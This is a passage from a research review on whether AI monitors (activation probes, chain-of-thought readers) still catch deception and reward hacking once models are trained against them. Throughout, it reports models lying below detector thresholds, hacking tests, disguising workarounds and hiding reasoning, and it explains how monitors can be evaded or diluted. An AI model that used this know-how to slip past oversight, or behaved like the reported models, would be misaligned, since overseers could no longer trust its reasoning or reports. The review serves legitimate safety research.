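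The experiment used a logistic-regression probe, trained on 5% of the data, to help label the rest. The labels imitate low-cost human raters who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie beats the truth in about 73% of comparisons, and a detected lie does so in about 12% according to the paper's formula, though its text gives 5%. A reward model was trained on these labels, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was then trained against it with GRPO. The detector therefore influenced the Llama model only through the reward model, which had learned to imitate the detector's verdicts.

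The GRPO runs used 150,000 rollouts. If the batch size of 512 is measured in rollouts, that is about 293 batches, or just under 590 optimizer steps at two updates per batch.

#### Detector accuracy

The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of the lies in the dataset, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. With the weaker detector, almost all of the model's lies scored below the detection threshold, so they earned close to the full reward of 2, compared with 1 for the truth. If the detector had caught the model's lies as often as it caught those in the dataset, a lie would have earned 0.29 on average, less than the truth.

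The switch from mostly honest to mostly deceptive models came at a detection rate of about 70 to 75% in the main results, but nearer 60% in an appendix. A more accurate reward model, trained on the true reward values instead of noisy comparisons, raised the switch point to about 75%. This reward model reflected the detector's output more closely, so the same detector and number of rollouts exerted more effective pressure.

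Some of the honesty seen with accurate detectors may come from a shortage of examples of successful evasion. If a detector catches 95% of lies, only one lie in twenty gives the reward model such an example. When the detector caught 88%, the more accurate reward model recognised only about 35% of undetected lies, compared with 55% when the detector caught 70%. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, in which case a detection rate that was safe here might not be safe for those models.

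#### The KL penalty

The KL penalty kept the model close to a version fine-tuned mainly on truthful answers. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but when the penalty coefficient was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The strength of the penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

The default coefficient was 0.1, a thousand times what Zhou and Tao used, although the two programs may calculate the penalty differently. At very low coefficients, the answers also collapsed into a repeated template. A developer would probably notice this, so a weak penalty does not always produce convincing evasion.

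#### Exploration

Cundy and Gleave also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the fixed pairs of answers without generating new ones during training. The deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detector settings, and the KL penalty made no clear difference to it.

DPO used two passes through the data in batches of 256, which is at most about 510 steps. The two methods therefore took a similar number of optimizer steps, but GRPO often produced deceptive models and DPO rarely did. The difference is that GRPO samples eight answers to each question and can reinforce whichever one gets past the reward model. For comparing these methods, the number of rollouts (150,000 for GRPO and zero for DPO) is a better measure of concealment effort than the number of steps.

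#### How much detection was left

Many of the evasive model's lies scored far above truthful answers but still below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but also caused more false alarms. The drop in detection at the original threshold therefore overstates how much worse the detector became at distinguishing lies from truthful answers.

The detector read the original model's activations, whichever model had written the text. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which trains a model to retract or correct invented claims, also computes its reward from the base model's features. Neither experiment can therefore show whether a model would learn to obfuscate its activations.

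### Updating the probe as the model changes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested the riskier design. Its probes read the model in training, and gradients passed through them into the weights. If $z_k(h_t)$ is the raw score of probe $k$ on token $t$, the loss for that token is

$$\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\ 1+z_k(h_t)\big)$$

It falls to zero only when every probe scores the token at −1 or below. A KL term on ordinary instructions limited other changes.

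The researchers started with models that comply with harmful requests. Models trained against a frozen probe soon evaded it and kept complying. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially and general ability stayed about the same. The models trained this way rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. In a separate experiment, training against updated deception probes made a 14-billion-parameter model more honest under pressure.

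After training, new linear probes could still separate harmful from harmless responses, and dishonest from honest ones, about as well as before. This is evidence against the idea that repeatedly refitting probes teaches a model to form representations that probes can't detect. But the only training signals were the probe loss and the KL term, so nothing rewarded the model for staying harmful. A coding model in a hackable environment gets more reward if it keeps hacking, so it would benefit much more from evading the probe.

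The updates also reused the original labeled responses, passing them through the current model each time. This corrects for changes in how the model represents known kinds of harm, but it can't train the probe to detect kinds that appear only during training.

### Experiments designed to defeat a monitor

Some studies set out to make evasion succeed, so they show what is possible rather than how often ordinary training would get there.

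*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that several kinds of activation monitor, including sparse-autoencoder detectors in the 2024 preprint, can miss harmful behaviour, though evasion lowered performance on a complex task. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that a monitor's robustness depended on how it pooled its scores across tokens. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness and colleagues, 2025) found that learned evasion can carry over to probes that were not used in training. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that such evasion can also survive refitting the monitors on the changed model.

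After the last two results, a new probe that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the behaviour has stopped.

### Sparse-autoencoder detectors

There is much less evidence about sparse-autoencoder detectors than about ordinary probes. Cundy and Gleave built one from 1,598 features whose descriptions mentioned lying or deceit. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for logistic regression on the raw activations of the same model. Logistic regression was also much better with only 300 labeled examples, although they had thought the preselected features might help when labels were scarce.

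They did not report training a model against the sparse-autoencoder detector, so this comparison covers only accuracy before training pressure. It is still relevant to training because, at the same false-positive rate, a less accurate detector catches fewer lies, and in their experiments a lower detection rate was associated with evasion. Interpretable features might make it easier to see why a detector failed. That would be a reason to use such a detector for auditing, but not evidence that it resists training pressure.

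### Ordinary changes that look like concealment

A probe can lose most of its detection rate even when the model does not change. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts, but 99% of those placed in very long prompts filled with code. It also missed 63% of attacks spread over several conversation turns.

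Averaging scores across tokens probably explains much of the failure on long prompts. Suppose that 50 tokens of a request score +5, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it, even though the representation of the attack hasn't changed.

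Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a high-scoring token. One such probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 8% of long harmless prompts. A version with more components flagged 82% of them. Kramár and colleagues did better with a probe that averages scores over short windows and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

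The same thing could happen during reinforcement learning if responses become longer. An averaging probe would catch fewer hacks, and the detection curve would fall just as it would if the model were learning to hide. To check for this, researchers can compare detection on responses of similar length, or measure it in a run that has the same task reward but no monitor. (Kramár and colleagues studied users' prompts, so their error rates don't carry over directly to a model's own responses.)

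Ordinary fine-tuning can also shift the activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them after routine updates. Compressing the weights to lower precision reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43% of cases, even though the training objective contained no monitor.

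The damage varied with the property being probed. Across all the updates, privacy probes had a large drop in 57% of cases and refusal probes in 8%. Harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 AUROC, but their detection rate at 1% false positives fell by a median of 10 percentage points. In a monitored run, a loss of that size could easily be mistaken for early concealment.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes related work that followed frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two open models. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and refitted ones was already present at the end of the supervised stage. If a developer fits a probe before supervised fine-tuning and adds it to the reward in reinforcement learning, the probe may have lost much of its accuracy before the model starts training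 against it.

### What refitting and held-out monitors can show

Duan found that newly trained probes recovered most of the performance lost to ordinary updates. In a smaller set of cases, aligning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, fixed all 111 probes that needed repair. This method was less reliable in the related work on training stages, where it sometimes performed worse than a refitted probe and sometimes worse than the unrepaired frozen probe.

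To identify why a probe's detection rate fell, researchers need a control run that is identical except that it has no monitor. Recovery after refitting does not identify the cause, because ordinary drift and pressure from a monitor can both move a representation without erasing it. Suppose a frozen probe's detection rate falls from 90% to 50% in the monitored run and from 90% to 75% in the control run. The monitor penalty then accounts for about 25 of the 40 points lost. If a refitted probe catches 88% in the monitored run, nearly all of the loss is recoverable. If it catches only 60%, refitting it on more labeled examples of the trained model's misbehaviour would help show whether the information is gone or the probe had too little data.

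A held-out monitor, which never influences training, can reveal evasion specific to the monitor in the reward. Cundy and Gleave recommend using one whenever a detector helps label training data. It should differ from the first monitor in its training data or in what it reads, because two probes fitted to the same examples at the same layer are likely to fail together.

Even a held-out monitor's score needs checking against behaviour. After training, Zhou and Tao ran their probe at the correct token on all the models. The probe had played no part in the reward in the runs with a commitment score, so it served as a held-out monitor for those runs. One of these models hacked in 88% of its programs, yet it would have looked safer to someone relying on the probe than another that hacked in only 16%. Their average probe scores were 0.25 and 0.54 respectively.

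The first model's programs averaged 0.61 when run through the unmonitored model instead, while the unmonitored model's own programs averaged 0.75. By these averages, different text accounts for 0.14 of the drop and different activations for the remaining 0.36. No activation monitor had penalised the first model, so the larger part of the drop arose without direct pressure on the probe's score. Zhou and Tao did not refit the probe for each run, so it is unclear whether a new probe would have ranked the two models correctly.

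## Loss of detection when no monitor is in the reward

Detection can fail even when no training effort goes into hiding. In one of Zhou and Tao's runs, a probe's score fell on a model that no probe had penalised. Yan and Hewitt's chain-of-thought monitor flagged only 18% of hacks on average in models whose reward contained no monitor. The task reward alone changes what a model writes, and it gives the model no reason to keep mentioning what a monitor looks for. If Yan and Hewitt's reward had included a monitor, most readers would have blamed it for the low detection rate, and only a control run without the monitor could have shown that they were wrong.

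### A penalty on the output can reach the reasoning

Many developers penalise only a model's output and leave its reasoning unscored, so that the model has no reason to hide anything there. Drori and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that this precaution can fail in two ways. The policy gradient shows both. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning, $o$ the output and $m(o)$ a penalty that depends only on the output. Then

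$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[m] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(o)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[m(o)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(o\mid z,x)\big]$$

The first term changes how likely each piece of reasoning is, depending on the output that followed it. Suppose a model has found a leaked answer, and the developer penalises outputs that mention the leak. The output mentions the leak 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. With a penalty of 1 per mention, the average penalty is 0.6 for reasoning that mentions the leak and 0.1 for reasoning that doesn't. Training will therefore favour reasoning that leaves the leak out, even though the penalty depends only on the output.

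The second term applies only to the model's output, but the same weights also produce the reasoning. A model that learns to write harmless-looking outputs may therefore also start to write harmless-looking reasoning.

Drori and colleagues propose a change to training for each route. The first leaves the penalty out of the reward for the reasoning tokens, which removes the first term. The second uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, which keeps the second term from altering the reasoning. The researchers report a better trade-off between monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training. Neither change alone blocks both routes, because a model that writes only reasoning still gets more reward for leaving things out if the penalty applies to its tokens.

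A record of training effort should therefore name the monitor that each budget refers to. In the example, the nominal budget is the whole run for the output monitor and zero for the chain-of-thought monitor, but training against the output monitor may still reduce detection by the chain-of-thought monitor.

The loss of detection can also spread to tasks where no penalty was applied. In *Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) used four datasets that allow reward hacking. They held one out and trained on the others, penalising either the reasoning or the summary the model writes afterwards. Both the hacking and its obfuscation carried over to the unseen task, even when only the summary was penalised.

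All four datasets involve reward hacking, so the result is weak evidence about other misbehaviour, such as sabotage. If a developer has already penalised outputs on other tasks, the monitor's detection rate may already be lower when a later experiment begins, and the cause will not appear in the new run's log.

### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

Yan and Hewitt's experiment had no penalty on outputs that looked suspicious either. For each task they wrote two rewards. One matched the instruction in the prompt and the other paid for something else:

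- In the length task, the prompt sets a word limit. The true reward pays for staying within it, and the misspecified reward pays for exceeding it.
- In the judging task, the model divides a score of 1 between a response from Gemini and one from Claude that people liked equally. The true reward favours an even split, and the misspecified reward favours 0.9 for Gemini.
- In the coding task, the true reward requires a program to pass all ten tests. The misspecified reward pays only if it passes at least one and fails at least one.

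They trained three open models on each reward and gave both versions the same prompts. The prompts contained no added cue, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. Many other tests of monitorability include one, so a monitor can succeed by noticing it in the reasoning. The monitor saw the instruction, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, and had to decide whether the model was pursuing the instruction.

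The models trained on the true reward hacked in 5% of responses on average, all on the coding task. Those trained on the misspecified reward hacked in 87%, with a minimum of 59% on coding and 93% on the other two tasks. No combination of model and task scored above 0.34 on either of two versions of g-mean². The first measures whether the monitor can predict a hack, adjusting for hacks that would have occurred anyway. The second measures whether the monitor can identify which of the two rewards the model trained on.

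On the length task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words after reasoning about how to stay within the limit. On the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company had produced a response. Any monitor that reads one response at a time would probably struggle to detect the bias toward Gemini, because it shows only across many responses.

A better monitor helped when the reasoning contained evidence to detect. On the length task, replacing gpt-4.1-mini with the stronger gpt-5.6-luna raised the first score for gpt-oss-20b from 0.03 to 0.31, partly because gpt-5.6-luna recognised long lists of topics as a sign that the response would be too long. On the judging task, it found almost nothing more than gpt-4.1-mini did.

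Yan and Hewitt also checked whether the reasoning affected the output. They gave the misaligned models' reasoning to the untrained models, which then wrote the response. On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit in 85 to 93% of responses. The reasoning was therefore steering the output towards the hack, but in a form that monitors mostly failed to recognise.

### Low from the start, or lost in training?

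As hacking rises over training, both scores stay low for all three models and tasks, so there is no early period of good detection from which to measure a half-point. According to the paper's title, misspecified rewards degrade monitorability, which suggests that it started higher than these curves show.

The early part of these curves is also hard to interpret. Yan and Hewitt set each word limit at the 90th percentile of the model's own response lengths so that hacks would be rare before training. The detection rate at that stage therefore depends on few examples, and some of those would be accidental overruns, where the model had no intention that its reasoning could reveal.

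The adjustment for hacks that would have happened anyway can make the score fall even if the monitor flags the same share of hacks throughout training. Suppose that early in training the misaligned model hacks in 12% of responses and the control in 10%, so only a sixth of the hacks are due to the misspecified reward. A monitor that flags 10% of hacks then gets an adjusted rate of 60%. If the misaligned model later hacks every time and the control never does, the same monitor gets an adjusted rate of 10%. Researchers who plot this score over training should plot the unadjusted detection rate beside it.

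On the coding task, some runs do seem to have lost information. The reasoning of the two gpt-oss models collapsed into short phrases such as "Output code" in some seeds, but in others it stayed long and included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for errors. The first score for gpt-oss-20b on this task averaged 0.27 over three seeds, with a spread of 0.27. For the length and judging tasks, the evidence fits a simpler explanation, that the models learned a new behaviour and never began to write about it. Detection still fails in that case, but calling it "obfuscated reasoning" is misleading because the reasoning had not revealed the behaviour earlier.

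### Training a model to describe its reward

Yan and Hewitt observe that models reason about whatever is in their prompt. Their remedy, reward description training, therefore puts a description of the actual reward in the prompt. The developer does not need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

During a first training run, the developer samples responses to 50 held-out prompts every ten steps and stores them with their rewards. The developer then gives another language model the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and it generates eight descriptions of what earns a high reward. The developer keeps the description that raises an untrained model's reward most when added to the prompt. A second run then starts from the original model. The developer adds the description to the prompt for half of the rollouts in each group, but the training step always uses the prompt without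 it, so the model learns to mention the reward unprompted.

For the misaligned models, the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85% on average. The score for predicting hacks rose by 24 points and the score for identifying the reward by 42. The averages over the three models hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Hacking, before → after | Score for predicting hacks | Score for identifying the reward |
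|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |

"Before" here means ordinary training on the misspecified reward. The fall in hacking on the length task comes mostly from gpt-oss-120b, which hacked in only 45% of responses after description training and whose scores didn't improve. In the other cases, the models kept hacking and wrote about it. The first coding score rose only slightly, partly because a program that fails all ten tests doesn't count as a hack. If a model tries to write faulty code and the program fails every test, a monitor that correctly detects the attempt is scored as giving a false positive.

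The false positives on the judging task are more serious. The inferred description of the *true* reward is an instruction to score the responses equally whatever their quality. Models trained with that description write it in their reasoning, and the monitor flags them even though they are doing what the developer wanted. If false positives were limited to 1%, the improvement on this task might be much smaller, but Yan and Hewitt do not report detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

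The method also needs many more rollouts. On the coding task, a second run of 800 steps needs another 102,400 if each step has 128. The responses stored during the first run add about 32,000, not counting any testing of the eight descriptions. If a developer learns that the reward favours programs that fail a test, the obvious response is to repair the reward. The method is therefore most useful where the reward is hard to repair, for instance when it comes from a large learned model.

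*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a remedy that needs neither a description of the reward nor feedback from a monitor. Like Anwar and colleagues' objective, it rewards mutual information between the reasoning and the output, but it focuses on the cases where estimated mutual information is lowest. It recovered some detection in models with compressed or obfuscated reasoning. It has not been tested for resistance to later monitor pressure or for transfer to other monitors.

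### Ordinary rewards that raised monitorability

Training without a monitor can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Earlier studies had described this improvement as a "free gift" of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general the improvement is. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 800 steps on different kinds of data, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. In their main test, they inserted a hint into a question and used g-mean² to score how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer.

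The table shows the average change for the two models on science, code and general questions. The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the score before training. The late gain is measured from that peak.

| Training data | Early gain (steps 0–300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
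| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Using the highest score overstates the gains somewhat. If nothing had changed and six checkpoints had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of the six would still beat the starting score by about 0.06 on average. The science result could be mostly noise, but the gains of 0.15 and 0.17 are harder to explain that way. Some results were clearly negative. The Qwen model trained on science became much harder to monitor on code questions and on a test for deliberately concealed ability.

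Xiong and colleagues also trained models for 600 steps on the other data and then 600 on instruction following. These models reached the highest peaks, 0.639 for Qwen and 0.566 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.633 and 0.500 for models trained on everything at once. But the two-stage models had 400 more steps in which to reach a peak, and the difference for Qwen is negligible.

Monitorability did not reliably improve as task performance improved. For DeepSeek, the two rose together on maths but often moved in opposite directions on other tasks. Monitorability usually rose as the model's responses became less varied, as they tend to during reinforcement learning. It also rose as the model attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. More surprisingly, it tended to be lower when the model attended more to its reasoning while answering.

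Xiong and colleagues warn that this pattern could give "a false sense of monitorability". A model that attends closely to its prompt will tend to mention a hint in it, even if its answer depends little on its written reasoning. To check this, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed too. Qwen models that scored well on hints mostly scored well on this test too, but for DeepSeek the agreement was uneven outside maths.

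### Why the results point in different directions

Neither Yan and Hewitt nor Xiong and colleagues rewarded the reasoning itself, so Kaufmann and colleagues' classes of aligned and conflicting rewards can't explain the difference. The quality of the reward is an obvious possible explanation. Careful reasoning about the question helps a model earn a reward for correct answers, but not when a faulty program earns more.

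The location of the evidence may matter more. In the hint tests, what the monitor must find is in the prompt, while in Yan and Hewitt's tests it is only in the reward and the model's learned behaviour. A model that mostly writes about its prompt will therefore look transparent in the hint tests and opaque in Yan and Hewitt's. Both papers found signs of this habit, one in the attention patterns and the other in reasoning that kept restating the instruction.

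Yan and Hewitt partly tested the alternative explanation that the models were avoiding an open contradiction between instruction and reward, by removing the word limit from the prompt and repeating the training. The average score for predicting hacks changed little, from 0.21 to 0.19. The score fell for two models and rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed many topics to cover. Detection can therefore be poor even without an explicit contradiction.

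*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) shows, without any training, how much detection depends on what the prompt makes explicit. Seven reasoning models were given prompts with an irrelevant detail, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices in a question about booking a flight. The user either mentioned the detail in passing or told the model to act on it and conceal having done so. When the model was told to conceal the influence, the monitor caught 60 to 94% of the resulting changes in behaviour, because the instructions leaked into the reasoning. With the passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four settings. In one of these, a system prompt asking the model to focus on practical factors cut detection further, from 16% to 5%, although the remark still influenced the choice.

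A high score on tests with explicit cues is weak evidence about hacks learned from a faulty reward. Giving the hint tests to Yan and Hewitt's misaligned models would help distinguish the two explanations. If those models scored well on hints and still hid their hacks, the location of the evidence would be the better explanation. If they also did badly on hints, the faulty reward would probably have damaged their reasoning more generally.

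### What a control run has to match

These results mean that a control run is needed even if detection does not fall in the monitored run. Suppose a monitorability score rises from 0.30 to 0.45 in the control, a gain like the one Xiong and colleagues measured with all four kinds of data. If the score stays at 0.30 in the monitored run, the penalty has lowered it by 0.15 relative to the control.

The control has to use the same training data and settings, because choices that seem minor can change the score as much as a monitor might. When Xiong and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on maths problems for 400 steps, its average score was 0.39 after easy problems and 0.21 after hard ones. Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29. A researcher who lengthens responses or adds harder problems at the same time as a monitor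 penalty can't separate the effects afterwards.

For activation probes, the control run also has to update the weights by the same method as the monitored run. In Duan's tests of frozen probes, large AUROC losses occurred in 54% of cases after QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model with compressed weights, and in 43% after LoRA alone. The control must also run as long as the monitored run. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes fitted to a model during training fell to almost chance within 1,500 further steps.

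One unmonitored run can't isolate every effect. Wong and colleagues run unmonitored and loophole-free controls, and also simulate monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These errors follow no pattern, so the model can't learn to exploit them. If a real monitor does worse than a simulated one of equal accuracy, the cause is therefore probably evasion or some other systematic weakness in the monitor. The 50% monitor penalises responses without carrying any information about hacking, so it could also show whether an uninformative penalty changes detection.

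Even matched runs can mislead if the models hack on different tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that reward hacking. Some versions had first learned a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. All of them learned to hack, and monitors caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' hacks. Most of that gap came from differences in which tasks each model hacked, rather than from concealment.

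An invented example shows the size that this effect can reach. A monitor catches 90% of hacks on simple tasks and 30% on complicated ones. If 80% of a model's hacks are on simple tasks, overall detection is 78%. If training shifts the mix so that only 30% are on simple tasks, detection falls to 48% with no change in how the model reasons about either kind. Researchers can correct for this by fixing the weights:

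$$D_{\text{fixed}}(b) = \sum_k w_k\, D_k(b)$$

where $D_k(b)$ is the detection rate on tasks of type $k$ after budget $b$, and $w_k$ is that type's share of hacks in a reference run. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the fixed rate in the example stays at 78%.

The control needs several seeds as well. If the spread of 0.27 in Yan and Hewitt's coding result is a standard deviation, comparing three monitored runs with three controls would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.43 on a 0-to-1 score. With ten runs on each side, as many as Wong and colleagues used, the margin would still be about 0.24. Duzan and Stickland also saw results diverge between two models they followed through checkpoints of reward-hacking training. Detection of passing remarks fell from 75% to 25% for an OLMo model and stayed between 88% and 94% for a GPT-OSS model. They had few checkpoints and small samples, and describe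 the results as illustrative. If a researcher had added a monitor penalty to the OLMo run and used the GPT-OSS run as the control, the penalty would have appeared to eliminate most of the monitor's detection.

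## Evidence and practice at AI developers

The reinforcement-learning experiments described so far ran for at most about 2,000 steps, mostly on small open models. AI developers train their own models on a much larger scale but seldom publish the number of steps or rollouts, so their documents can show whether detection changed but rarely how much training that took.

### Two frontier training runs

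In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues followed two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI applied no direct pressure to the style or content of the reasoning, so nominally no training effort went into hiding from a chain-of-thought monitor. The runs are therefore closer to very large control runs than to tests of concealment.

The suite has 13 evaluations, all scored by g-mean² with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Some resemble Xiong and colleagues' hint tests. Others use problems that can only be solved with one of a few known theorems, and the monitor checks the reasoning for one of them. The rest have an outcome that researchers can check directly, such as a coding task that can only be passed by tampering with the tests.

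Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, except for a considerable drop in the middle of the Codex Max run. Guan and colleagues describe these changes without giving numbers. They conclude that reinforcement learning does not meaningfully degrade monitorability at this scale, though OpenAI also calls the runs "only two datapoints". For o3, the score fell on three of the simpler evaluations. The model had probably come to reason less on two of them. The third gives the model an incentive to underperform, but the effect of that incentive had shrunk almost to nothing, so the score was mostly noise.

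In both training runs, monitorability largely followed the length of the reasoning. But the weights, the reasoning length and the range of problems the model can solve all change together during training, so this correlation can't show that making a model reason for longer would restore lost detection. Running the same trained model at several effort settings gives better evidence that length matters, because the weights are fixed. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor in that comparison, although a higher setting may also change what the model writes about.

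A smaller experiment shows that length is only part of the explanation. Guan and colleagues rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, mainly because the reasoning became much shorter, but it kept dropping after the length had stabilised. In a second run they penalised mentions of three topics, including reward hacking, and monitorability fell slightly on one of the 13 evaluations. They suspect that these topics rarely came up in the training data. If so, the penalty was in place for the whole run but rarely applied, and the result is weak evidence that targeted penalties are harmless.

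OpenAI also trained a series of models spanning two orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, then gave each one reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. At similar capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger model that reasoned briefly. OpenAI calls the disadvantage of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one is far from the trend, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

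None of these results includes a detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. In most of the misbehaviour tests, false alarms rather than missed cases kept the scores down. Guan and colleagues did not calibrate their monitors on ordinary traffic, where they expect fewer false alarms.

### How well models control their own reasoning

A model might also hide its reasoning deliberately, without any training against a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of one ability this would require. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. A model's controllability score is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction. OpenAI tested 13 models. No frontier model scored above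 15.4%, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further post-training reduced it. Controllability fell by more than a factor of ten over one reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Longer reasoning may explain some of that drop. If a model has a 98% chance of obeying the instruction in each sentence of its reasoning, independently of the others, it complies throughout 10 sentences 82% of the time, but throughout 100 sentences only 13% of the time. If training made the OLMo model reason for longer, its score would have fallen even if it controlled each sentence as well as before. The run was on maths, which may also have made the model worse at following unusual instructions.

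OpenAI describes the test as a proxy, because the ideal test would use a model with its own misaligned goal and a reason to hide it. Hiding a plan might take less control than writing in lowercase, since a model can often do it by leaving out one sentence. Low controllability also does not protect against training pressure, because a penalty on incriminating text can remove that text from a model's reasoning even if the model could not have removed it when asked.

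### GPT-6 Astra

The reassuring result did not hold for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements, along with results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

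| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Maths time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first row compares reasoning of similar length, which removes most of the problem with the OLMo result. The last row shows how long a person would need to solve competition problems that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of these problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

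Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo's fell. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and "quite confident" that the model's architecture did not cause the rise. The architecture had drawn attention because Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers more than once. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in a form no one can read.

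In tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, most of the loss came from short reasoning that left out the evidence, and sometimes from empty or nearly empty traces. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed on three evaluations but remained on two others. In one of these two, a patient's own opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint.

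Astra was easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw only their actions, though on one test it scored better only because it was worse at hiding leaked figures. Astra was generally harder to monitor when the monitor saw both reasoning and actions. When instructed to avoid detection, Astra could often evade monitors that read only its reasoning, but it failed to hide reasoning that a difficult task required.

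If OpenAI is right about the training, this is a substantial loss of monitorability with almost no training aimed directly at concealment. One plausible cause is the ability to solve harder problems without written reasoning, which OpenAI found correlates with controllability. Pressure from graders that saw only the outputs is also plausible, since smaller experiments found spillover from such pressure. OpenAI does not describe a matched run that would separate the two causes.

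The loss also makes another result in the system card harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and had a monitor grade the outcomes for misaligned behaviour. The monitor flagged 73 serious cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. Weaker detection could explain the whole drop only if the monitor's detection rate on Astra were about 47% of its rate on GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting data, which a monitor can often recognise without reading the model's reasoning, but more plausible for subtle deception. OpenAI also has alignment evaluations that check behaviour directly, and it advises readers to consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting its alignment results.

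### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

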